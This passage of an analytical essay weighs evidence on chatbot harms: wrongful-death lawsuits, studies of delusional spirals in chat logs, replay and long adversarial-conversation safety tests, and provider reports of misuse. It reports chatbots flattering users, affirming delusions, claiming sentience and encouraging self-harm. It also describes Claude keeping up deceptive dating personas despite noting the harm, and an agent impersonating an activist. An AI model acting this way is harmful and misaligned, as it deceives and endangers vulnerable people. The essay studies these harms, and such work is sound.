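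ChatGPT contributed to this death only if it gave the advice, Wan followed it when she otherwise would have kept taking her medicine or stopped more safely, and the lack of medicine helped cause the death. The messages bear on the first point, and reporters from *The New York Times* have read some of them, so the public doesn't have to rely only on the lawyers' account. The drug level in her blood bears on the other two, but a medical examiner can't tell from it why she stopped her medicine, and Wan already wanted to take less. People with epilepsy also sometimes die suddenly even when they take all their prescribed medicine.

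Even so, a jury could check more of this chain of events than in the Raine case. It could compare the dates in the plan with the pills she had left and with the laboratory result, whereas nobody can measure how much a reply changed a teenager's wish to live. The parents filed the suit in late October 2026, and OpenAI had not yet answered in court when IBTimes UK covered it shortly afterwards. A spokesperson called the circumstances heartbreaking and said newer models were better at recognising when someone needs urgent care.

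Character.AI settled a first group of suits before any court had tested the evidence. Megan Garcia sued the company after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its invented personas, died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed her claims about the chatbot's design and the lack of warnings to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. The case settled before the court reached the merits, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes.

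OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (2026) dates the agreement in principle to January 2026. The agreement covered Garcia's suit and four related ones, on confidential terms and with no admission of wrongdoing. The settlement is weak evidence about what happened to Sewell Setzer, because a company may settle either because it expects to lose or because a trial about a dead child would badly damage its reputation even if it won, and parents also have reasons to avoid a trial. The settlement also ended Garcia's lawyers' chance to demand the company's internal documents. Other suits against Character.AI were still going on in June 2026, and one of them may still make those documents public.

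### More than fifty suits and no finding

Nobody publishes an exact count of the lawsuits. In mid-October 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported "dozens" of private suits against OpenAI. The twelve coordinated cases, the thirty suits filed together in September, nine suits by US states and one by British Columbia add up to 52, not counting those by Wan's parents and Soelberg's estate.

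The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to how many people have been hurt. Field (2026), in *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting*, reports that all thirty of the September suits concern one school shooting in Canada and that the plaintiffs are surviving teachers, staff and students. A single event can add more suits than all the coordinated cases together. The number also leaves out teenagers who were harmed but whose parents never look at their phones.

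Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, each in its own courts. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the states argue that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe, although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. They want changes to the chatbot, civil penalties, damages and the profits made from young users who were harmed, according to *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026). Because the states are relying largely on consumer protection law, one could win by showing that OpenAI's public statements were misleading, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

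Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports OpenAI's reply that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. That average could still include a few very heavy users. If one teenager in a hundred spent four hours a day on ChatGPT, as Adam Raine reportedly did, and the other 99 spent ten minutes, the average would be just over 12 minutes.

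So far, the rulings have been procedural, deciding which cases belong together and which may continue. No court has decided whether a chatbot contributed to any of these deaths. More of the coming rulings may also be decided on points of law. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported in late November that OpenAI had asked a Florida court to dismiss suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that established law does not recognise such claims. If the judge agrees, the question of what ChatGPT contributed will remain undecided.

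Until a trial, most of what the public has is complaints, which establish only that someone has made an allegation in court. James Gates has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 because they considered the evidence insufficient. A civil suit requires less proof than a criminal case, so Gates may still be right, but filing a suit adds nothing to the evidence prosecutors already had.

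A complaint can also cite stronger evidence that outsiders have not yet seen. Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, and his parents have sued OpenAI. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claim that the police investigation found no history of mental illness and named prolonged philosophical discussions with an AI as a contributing factor. If so, the police went further than the medical examiner did in Wan's case. But this is the family's account, and it is unclear how the police reached their conclusion. The lack of a recorded mental illness is also weaker evidence in a teenager than in an adult, because teenagers often tell nobody about their symptoms.

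A full transcript shows what the user and the chatbot wrote and when, but not whether the user believed a reply or what he did after closing the app. A trial would add internal documents, medical experts, relatives under cross-examination and messages that neither side had quoted. A California jury would then decide whether a defect or the company's negligence was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in the death, though not necessarily the only one. A verdict against OpenAI would be the best evidence yet about one person and one version of ChatGPT. A verdict for OpenAI would be harder to interpret, since jurors might believe the replies did harm and still accept OpenAI's argument that Raine misused ChatGPT.

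Courts will also see some kinds of harm much more often than others. According to Mondaq's article, a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against an online gambling company because the state's law required a physical injury for product liability. If courts treat chatbots the same way, a user who lost a year and most of her friends to a chatbot will rarely get to trial, and the legal record will consist mostly of deaths and violence.

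### General and specific causation

General and specific causation are easily confused in these cases. General causation means that chatbots raise the risk of a harm, here suicide, among their users. Specific causation means that a chatbot contributed to a particular person's death.

There are very detailed records of a few individuals who used chatbots, but none of the lawsuits rests on a comparison of suicide rates between users and similar non-users. Lawsuits over medicines and chemicals often work in the opposite order, beginning with general causation, which is whether the product can cause the harm at all. Researchers compare thousands of people who took a drug with similar people who did not, and the question of whether it harmed a particular patient comes afterwards.

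Either claim can be true without the other. Chatbots could prevent more suicides than they contribute to, even if ChatGPT contributed to Adam Raine's. They could also raise the overall risk of suicide without having had any effect on him.

Even a solid statistical result would be weak evidence about a single case unless the effect were large. Suppose 100 people in some group would have died by suicide without chatbots, and 110 died with them. The chatbots then account for ten of the 110 deaths, or about 9 per cent, but the statistics don't show which ten. In general, if chatbots multiply the risk by *R*, they account for (*R* − 1)/*R* of the deaths, which exceeds one half only if the risk more than doubles. If the effect is smaller, a family that has to show that a chatbot more likely than not contributed to a death needs evidence about that death, such as the chat transcript.

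### The deaths to expect anyway

We cannot tell whether the long and growing list of deaths in the lawsuits is evidence of general causation without knowing how many users would have died by suicide if chatbots had no effect.

In OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company put the number of people who use ChatGPT each week at more than 900 million. The World Health Organization estimated about 727,000 suicides worldwide in 2021, roughly 9 for every 100,000 people. At that rate, 900 million people would have

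900,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 81,000

suicides a year, or about 220 a day.

This estimate is only good to an order of magnitude. ChatGPT's users don't represent the world's population, because children under 13 are not supposed to use it and people without internet access can't. Suicide rates also differ widely between countries, between men and women and between age groups. The figure would be 126,000 at 14 per 100,000, which is close to the rate in the United States, and 45,000 at 5 per 100,000. The number of weekly users has also changed since February, and they are not the same people every week.

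Even with these corrections, the list of deaths is not evidence of an excess. A hundred deaths would be about 0.12 per cent of the 81,000 a year. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1 per cent, about 810 more people would die each year, many times the number whose families have sued, but the increase would be too small to notice in the total. Lawyers could also find enough terrible transcripts to fill a complaint even if ChatGPT lowered the risk by 1 per cent and about 810 fewer people died each year.

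Even if talking to a chatbot about suicide made no difference, many people would do so and later die by suicide, so such a case is not surprising in itself. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of users have such a conversation in a given week, which amounts to well over a million people, and suicide is surely much more common among them than among other users. A study that simply compared heavy users with light ones would have the same problem, because people in distress may turn to a chatbot more often.

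The base rate gives no reason to expect the content of the messages, such as a chatbot telling a boy to hide an injury or asking him not to leave out a sign he wants his family to find. Such replies are one way the chatbot could have contributed to his death, and parts of this explanation can be checked against other evidence. Adam's parents can testify to what they saw in his room in the last days of March and what they would have done if they had seen more. A jury would have to infer whether he would then have been alive two weeks later.

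## Chat logs of nineteen users with delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. These logs are a much fuller record than legal complaints, in which lawyers choose the messages to quote.

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that does not change despite conflicting evidence. In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot reinforce a false belief over a series of exchanges. Newspapers often call this "AI psychosis". Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which they consider broader. That term also names a symptom instead of a diagnosis, and it fits the known cases better. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that accounts of these cases mention delusions far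 more often than hallucinations or disordered thought.

The spirals often began with ordinary tasks. One user was writing a screenplay with a chatbot and had it play a recurring character. The user developed romantic feelings for it after it produced love letters. Another user came to believe, from a chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, that they had found a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. A third died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

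### How the researchers collected and coded the logs

From September 2025 to January 2026, Moore and colleagues ran a survey for people willing to share their chats with researchers studying unintended harm from chatbots. They advertised it on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. More logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that a chatbot has harmed them, and journalists referred people whose stories they had already investigated. The researchers left out logs in languages other than English, files that were hard to process, and logs without signs of delusion. All 19 users showed delusional thinking because the researchers had selected for it.

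The largest log has 121,415 messages and the smallest 125, and two users account for nearly half of all messages. Five logs consist of a single conversation. Eleven are dated and cover periods from just under a year to almost three years. The median conversation has 14 messages, but the longest has 5,067. Where Moore and colleagues could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

After reading samples of the logs, the team drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots said. The codes for users' messages included expressing a delusion, voicing suicidal thoughts and treating the chatbot as a person. Those for chatbots' messages included claiming to have feelings, declaring romantic interest and telling the user that their ideas have historic importance. The researchers couldn't code every message by hand, so they used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It read each message together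 with the three before it and rated how well a code fitted from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of at least 7 counted as a match, but codes about self-harm and violence required at least 9.

To check the model's work, three people judged each of 560 sample messages. Moore and colleagues report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.61 among the three people and 0.57 between the model and their majority judgment.

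Those two figures are close, but the model's errors are mostly overcounts. In the randomly drawn half of the sample, the human majority found 25 matches and the model found 49. The model's percentages are therefore probably too high on average, though the error varies by code. For the two most sensitive codes, two researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts.

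### What the messages contained

By the model's count, 15.5 per cent of user messages showed delusional thinking, while chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 per cent. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point.

More than 80 per cent of chatbot messages had at least one marker of sycophancy, the tendency to agree or flatter at the expense of accuracy, although a caption in the same paper gives the figure as more than 70 per cent. Some of these markers are innocent. For example, 36.3 per cent of chatbot messages restated what the user had said to show understanding, as a good therapist does.

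Moore and colleagues also measured how long conversations continued after each kind of message, adjusting for how far into the conversation the message came. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50 per cent longer. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may both talk longer and bring up love and consciousness more often. If the second explanation is right, a chatbot that avoided these subjects might not shorten the conversations.

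When users expressed romantic interest, the chatbot often did the same. In the three messages after a user did so, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

The chatbot responded inconsistently to users in crisis. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. When they expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases and discouraged violence in 16.7 per cent. Another passage in the paper gives 17 per cent for encouragement, which may be the discouragement figure reported by mistake.

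### What 19 logs can and cannot establish

The logs are direct evidence of how the conversations developed because they record both sides in order, often over many months. A researcher can look up who first mentioned supernatural powers and how the chatbot responded when the user had doubts. One user who had been discussing AI sentience cited articles and the views of people they knew as evidence against it, but the chatbot dismissed that evidence. It later persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others wanted to suppress. Someone who read only the end of this log would not learn that the frightened user had tried to check the belief.

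The logs can't show how common delusional spirals are. These 19 people volunteered, or a journalist or support group put them forward, and nobody knows how many others had similar experiences and kept them private. The cases are also severe, unlike the milder distortions that turn up in ordinary use.

The logs also cannot show that the chatbots caused the delusions, because there is no comparison group. If the logs of 19 equally heavy users who had stayed well also contained sycophancy in 80 per cent of chatbot messages, sycophancy alone would not explain why only one group became deluded, though it might still be dangerous for vulnerable people. If the figure were 40 per cent, sycophancy would look more like a cause, but the deluded users might have prompted it with their own messages. Moore and colleagues also had no official diagnoses or records of the users' mental health.

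### Whether the chatbot leads or follows

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used logs from the same 19 users to investigate who influences whom. A language model classified each message, labelling 28.6 per cent of chatbot messages and 15.3 per cent of user messages as endorsing a delusion.

Mehta and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades from turn to turn. For a user's next message, it has the form

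log-odds of a delusion = baseline + *a* × (recent delusional messages from the chatbot) + *b* × (recent delusional messages from the user)

A matching equation describes the chatbot's next message. The numbers *a* and *b* measure how strong each influence is at first, and a separate rate sets how quickly it fades.

Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, with an initial strength of 5.68 that halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's influence on users started at only 1.25 but took nearly twice as long to halve, so it was the stronger influence after about two turns. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest in total. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional.

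Mehta and colleagues' model fitted the logs much worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user. They take this as support for a feedback loop and against the view that the chatbot merely echoes the user. Under their test, the chatbot may be influencing the user if adding its past messages predicts the user's next message better than the user's own past messages do alone.

Other things could produce the same pattern, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge. A user who hasn't slept for three nights may become steadily more deluded, and the chatbot's replies may only reflect that. Labelling errors could also produce the pattern. The labelling model missed about one in five of the user messages that human raters considered delusional. If the chatbot responded to a delusion that the labelling model had missed, its reply would help to predict the user's next message without having influenced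 the user. The labelling model was also given the three preceding messages as context, so a wild reply from the chatbot could have made the model more likely to label the user's next message as delusional. An experiment could avoid most of these problems, but deliberately drawing people into delusions would be unethical.

### Evidence from psychiatric patients

Clinicians can learn things a chat log may not contain, such as how a patient slept and which drugs they took. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department after a week of strange behaviour. It began after an event where he took a large amount of psilocybin mushrooms with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had since slept about five hours in six nights, and he believed his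 brain had been rewired and perfected. He had spent much of that time talking to ChatGPT and later gave his doctors the transcript.

ChatGPT had told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. It also gave some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness and describe any contribution from the chatbot as speculative.

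The chatbot's effect on his treatment seems easier to establish, though still uncertain. In the emergency department he refused the antipsychotic olanzapine, citing advice from a chatbot, and the transcript contains such advice. But weeks later, after agreeing to restrictions on his chatbot use, he stopped taking olanzapine against medical advice, so he might have refused it the first time even without the chatbot.

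*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months. The chatbot's replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a low fever, fluctuating confusion and total insomnia, so a physical illness might have caused her delusions without the chatbot.

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the electronic notes of a large Danish psychiatric service for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT". According to PsyPost, they found 181 notes about 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read the notes independently, discussed their disagreements, and identified 38 patients for whom chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences. The most common of these consequences was a worsening of delusions, in eleven patients.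 The notes also described 20 patients whom chatbots had helped with practical tasks.

The OECD incident monitor entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) gives the study's size as 54,000 patients. It also states that chatbot use "directly led to" worse mental health and suicides, a much stronger claim than Olsen and colleagues' "potentially harmful".

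As a rate, 38 out of 126 is too high, because psychiatrists are more likely to note a patient's chatbot use if it seems to be causing trouble. Many psychiatrists probably never asked about chatbot use, so 38 out of 54,000 is too low. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that entries about potentially harmful use increased over time, but chatbot use was also growing, and news stories may have prompted more doctors to ask about it.

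Shah and Morrin cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. This estimate doesn't give the missing rate either because, as with suicide, ChatGPT would have such users even if it had no effect on them.

Little research has been published so far. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) included 119 articles, seven of them on "AI psychosis". Six of the seven proposed explanations without testing them on new data, and the other tested chatbots with simulated users. Counts of published cases can also be misleading. Another review, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, includes an expert commentary and a literature review among its numbered "cases".

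### Cause, amplifier or new theme

Chatbots might cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well. They might also worsen an existing or emerging illness, making beliefs firmer or episodes longer.

A more sceptical view is that chatbots only give an existing illness a new theme. People have long built the technology of their time into their delusions. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and radio, television and now AI have appeared in delusions since. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* examines 29 judgments about people whose delusions referred to AI, and AI was central to the delusions in 15 of them. This is weak evidence about chatbots, since a person can have delusions about AI without ever talking to a chatbot.

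Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that psychiatric vulnerability comes first and leads people to use chatbots heavily, which then worsens their condition. If so, a simple comparison of heavy and light users would exaggerate the chatbots' effect.

The three explanations predict different things:

| If chatbots are | New cases of psychosis | Existing illness |
|---|---|---|
| a cause | More common among users than among similar non-users | May or may not change |
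| an amplifier | May rise if mild symptoms become severe enough to diagnose | Longer or more severe episodes, especially with a chatbot that agrees a lot |
| a new theme | No change | No change except in what the delusions are about |

A rise in new cases would count against the view that AI only gives delusions a new theme, but it would not show whether chatbots cause delusions or amplify existing ones. To find out, researchers would need to know whether people had symptoms before they began using a chatbot heavily, preferably from records made at the time. They would also need a comparison with similar people who used no chatbot or used one that disagreed with them more often. A company that makes its chatbot less agreeable on a known date creates a rough experiment. If hospital admissions for delusions then fell among its users and stayed the same among everyone else, the chatbot had probably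 been causing or amplifying delusions.

So far the evidence fits amplification best, though it is far from proof. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Still, the logs are hard to reconcile with the view that chatbots provide only a theme for delusions, because a chatbot, unlike a radio, can answer a user's doubts and help work out the details of the user's theory.

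The evidence that chatbots can make a healthy person delusional is weaker. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a man with no previous diagnosis who spent three weeks convinced he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. But anyone who becomes psychotic for the first time may have no previous diagnosis, whether or not they have used a chatbot.

### Replaying the logs to newer models

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) turned the logs into a test for newer models. They selected 677 conversation histories (589 unique) from 18 of the users, with up to 20 messages per history. They chose each one because it showed one of 16 chatbot behaviours, most of them harmful.

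At each user message, the model under test receives the original conversation up to that point and generates its own reply. Another language model, GPT-5.1, judges whether the reply shows the behaviour in question. For the next user message, the history contains the original chatbot's reply instead of the new one.

| | Delusional content | Romantic or friendly attachment | Help with self-harm or violence |
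|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |

The original replies score so badly partly because the researchers picked conversations in which the chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies, but when run again on the same conversations, it produced delusional content in only 50.3 per cent of cases. GPT-5.4 appears to improve on the original replies by about 71 percentage points, but rerunning GPT-4o gives about half of that improvement. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with the second run of GPT-4o, and the fall from 50.3 to 15.6 per cent is still large.

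Newer and larger models did not always do better. GPT-4o produced more delusional content than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 32.3 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment about twice as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Twenty messages is also very few compared with a conversation of 5,067. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. Every 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional content by about 4 percentage points after the researchers allowed for the possibility that a longer history contains more bad replies for a model to imitate.

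A replay keeps the user's messages fixed. Suppose a user presents a theory of time travel, and the new model points out a mistake in the second line. The real user might have corrected the mistake, become annoyed or left. In the replay, the user's next message may instead thank the chatbot for its praise, because the original chatbot praised the theory. The test therefore shows how well a model recovers when a conversation has already gone wrong. Mehta and colleagues argue that chatbots need this ability, since some harmful replies are inevitable and chatbots tend to repeat their own errors. But a replay can't show whether the same user would have entered a spiral with the newer model.

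### Simulated users

Unlike a fixed log, a simulated user can react to what the chatbot writes. In September, *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three models that anyone can download. One copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful request, either for specialised medical advice or for dangerous information about weapons, and another copy answered. A separate classifier labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

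For short conversations, Salmani and Lewis had both sides write two alternatives at every step, which produced 2,048 possible conversations from one opening request. They repeated this ten times for each model and request. For long conversations, they ran 2,500 conversations without branching for each model and request, until the chatbot had replied 51 times. Depending on the model and request, 85 to 100 per cent of first replies were safe, compared with 38 to 61 per cent of sixth replies and 15 to 44 per cent of 51st replies.

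The simulated user's messages generally became milder over the long conversations, while the model's replies got worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's earlier concessions may make later ones more likely, much as Mehta and colleagues found with delusions. But they did not isolate the cause, and a user can still pursue a harmful aim in mildly worded messages.

The study did not involve delusions, and a person in a delusional spiral usually believes what they write and isn't trying to wear down a safeguard. But the study does show that a safe first reply is poor evidence that replies late in a long conversation will also be safe.

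Simulations can't show whether a real person would come to believe the chatbot, lose sleep or stop seeing friends. A simulated user doesn't get bored, so it may continue for 51 replies where most people would have given up after three. Its reactions also depend on the model behind it and the researchers' instructions. If researchers instruct it to become more convinced whenever the chatbot agrees, the conversation will spiral whether or not real people behave that way.

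### Judging the whole conversation

Many safety tests grade only one reply, often the last. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a clinical argument in *JMIR Mental Health*, Morrin (2026) proposes judging the whole dialogue. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are sending him messages through the street lights. The chatbot agrees with him for 39 turns and then recommends a doctor. It would pass a test that grades only the last reply. Morrin wants tests to report when a chatbot first confirms a delusion, how it handles contradictions, and whether its safety advice comes early and continues.

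Psychosis-bench already scores chatbots throughout 12-turn scenarios. In October 2025, OpenAI published a 40-turn test about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable. Morrin argues that researchers should check short tests like these against much longer conversations, because harmful spirals often last hundreds of exchanges. Checking single replies would still be essential for acute dangers.

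How a chatbot ends a conversation may matter too. Many chatbots refuse abruptly when a user mentions suicide, and a test may count the refusal as a success. Morrin points out that people whose psychotherapy ends prematurely tend to have poorer outcomes. This does not show that a chatbot's refusal harms anyone, but it is a reason to test what happens to people after a refusal.

The text of a chat doesn't reliably show the state of the person who wrote it. Two people can write the same sentence about having a special mission when one is calm and the other hasn't slept for days. Morrin therefore suggests asking participants after a short conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers could also follow their sleep and behaviour.

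For serious illness, Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected cases, invite patients to donate their transcripts, and link these to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. This would add the medical information that the 19 logs lack. The collection would also need transcripts from similar patients who used chatbots without apparent harm, because suspected cases alone would have the same selection problem as the logs.

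## A network of fake dating apps

In April 2026, at least 25,000 people were writing to a chatbot on dating apps that promised them human company, whereas the 19 people in the chat logs knew they were writing to one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases in which people misused the company's chatbot, Claude, labels the scheme GTG-15001. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's term for anyone it finds abusing AI.

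An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising that everyone on the apps was human. Over two weeks, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas, which accounted for about 2.36 million messages.

### How the apps worked

The apps targeted users in the United States, who swiped through a feed of profiles. About three quarters of the profiles were Claude personas. The rest belonged to real people the studio had recruited as gig workers, and users had no way to tell the two apart. Matches and messages used up an allowance, and users bought more with in-app coins, so the studio had a reason to keep every conversation going.

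The studio instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each user through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. The gig workers did what Claude couldn't, such as making live video calls and following users on social media. A user who had seen one match's face on video had less reason to doubt the others. But a worker's attention wasn't evidence of interest, because the studio paid the workers for each message, call and follow. For the messages, an AI model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one.

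If 25,000 people shared 2.36 million messages, they averaged about 94 each, or nearly seven a day. Some users presumably stopped after a greeting, so others must have had conversations far longer than the average.

Anthropic found that the studio's instructions read like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and that neither the deception nor the charges were visible within any exchange. A flirtatious message from an invented character does no harm to someone who asked to talk to one. These users had not, but the promise that everyone was human appeared in the advertising, not in the chat. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude mentioned the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character, including some where the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

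### What the users lost

Anthropic does not say how much money users lost or how many of them paid. It also identifies no one who was harmed in any other way. Its account leaves out how long the apps had been running before April, what happened to the users who confided that they were ill, and whether anyone later told the 25,000 people that most of their matches were software.

Nobody has published the total amount that users lost, and Anthropic's figures are compatible with a wide range. Users would have lost $50,000 if one in twenty spent $40, or $2.5 million if half spent $200 each. The app stores and payment processors could probably work out the real total, and Anthropic did pass details of the apps to Apple and Google.

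Some users very likely lost money, since anyone who bought coins to write to a persona was paying for something the studio had lied about. Emotional harm is harder to establish, because the chat would often look the same whether a lonely user enjoyed the attention or turned down a real date because of it.

Anthropic could read both sides of these conversations and count them, so it observed the deception. But there is almost no record of how the deception harmed users, so that harm is an inference. In the lawsuits, by contrast, the deaths are certain, but the public has seen only the messages that lawyers chose.

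### What a provider can see

This kind of evidence is threat intelligence. An investigation usually begins when an automated detector or an outside tip leads a company to someone who seems to be misusing its chatbot. Investigators read the person's requests and the chatbot's responses, look for connected accounts, try to find out who runs them, and ban the accounts. Companies describe some of these cases in public reports.

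The result is direct evidence of what the operators did with the chatbot, including the 4,700 personas, which no newspaper could have counted. Anthropic can see victims only if their words pass through the model, as they did on the dating apps. If a swindler asks the model for a letter and mails it, Anthropic sees the letter but not the person who opens it. Anthropic writes of the influence operations in the same collection that "our visibility into these operations ends once it's live", after which it depends on public sources and other companies.

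An AI company may also have an incomplete view of what operators do, because they can use other companies' models. The dating apps used Claude for the personas, a smaller model from another company for the gig workers' suggested replies, and an image model for the profile pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. If the user had edited those reports with another tool, OpenAI would have seen only the refused request.

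The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and calls them the most notable and novel it has found. They are therefore a poor guide to ordinary misuse, and counting them does not show how common it is. OpenAI (2025) disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Like the totals in the incident databases, that number depends partly on how hard people look. It would rise if OpenAI hired more investigators, even if misuse stayed the same.

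Careless operators are probably over-represented among those caught. Some of the scammers OpenAI caught had asked ChatGPT for tax advice and given their occupation as "scammer". The staff of three Iranian propaganda operations repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. A scammer who asks only for help with a polite message to a woman named Linda looks like thousands of other users, and investigators may never notice him.

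Outsiders can rarely check what the companies report. Anthropic published several of the dating apps' names and web addresses, so a researcher could confirm that the apps existed. The researcher would need Anthropic's logs to confirm that Claude wrote the messages or that 25,000 people received them. An entry in an incident database does not necessarily provide independent evidence. The OECD's *OpenAI Blocks Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used for Disinformation Campaign* (2026), for instance, is an incident monitor entry about a campaign that OpenAI itself had disclosed.

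The companies also have their own interests. In June 2026 OpenAI reported on a Chinese-linked campaign against American data centres, which OpenAI has been raising money to build. CyberScoop pointed out that the company "is not a neutral party", but also that it had not blamed foreign propaganda for Americans' opposition to data centres. Publishing investigations makes a company look vigilant. It has less to gain from reporting that its own chatbot kept up a romantic pretence with people in acute distress, so that part of Anthropic's account is easier to believe.

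### The impersonated activist

Another case in Anthropic's collection involved far fewer people but may have put them in more danger. Anthropic calls it GTG-84006 and links it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement in exile. The operators had an AI agent built on Claude clone a real activist's personal Telegram account. They had it read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, and told it in Persian that it was now him. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know that an AI was involved.

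Unlike the dating personas, which had to win strangers' trust, the false activist started with trust that the real activist had earned. The operators analysed about 52,000 archived messages from the false activist's conversations and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also sent an invented breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Separately, they collected material from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people in Iran by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history.

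Anthropic reports no resulting arrests or other injuries. The deception and the misuse of the activist's name did happen, but the most serious harm is still only a possibility. If the Iranian authorities obtained the profiles, they would have a list of people who had talked politics with someone they believed was an activist. Nobody has reported that this happened, though a person arrested because of the profiles might not know the reason.

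The activist knows which messages he wrote, so he could check part of this account better than any researcher. Anthropic does not name him, which is probably the right decision for his safety and that of his contacts, but it means that no reporter can ask him. Anthropic could not establish how far the movement's leaders directed the operation, although at least four of the people running it worked for the movement's official media.

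### Dating and recovery scams

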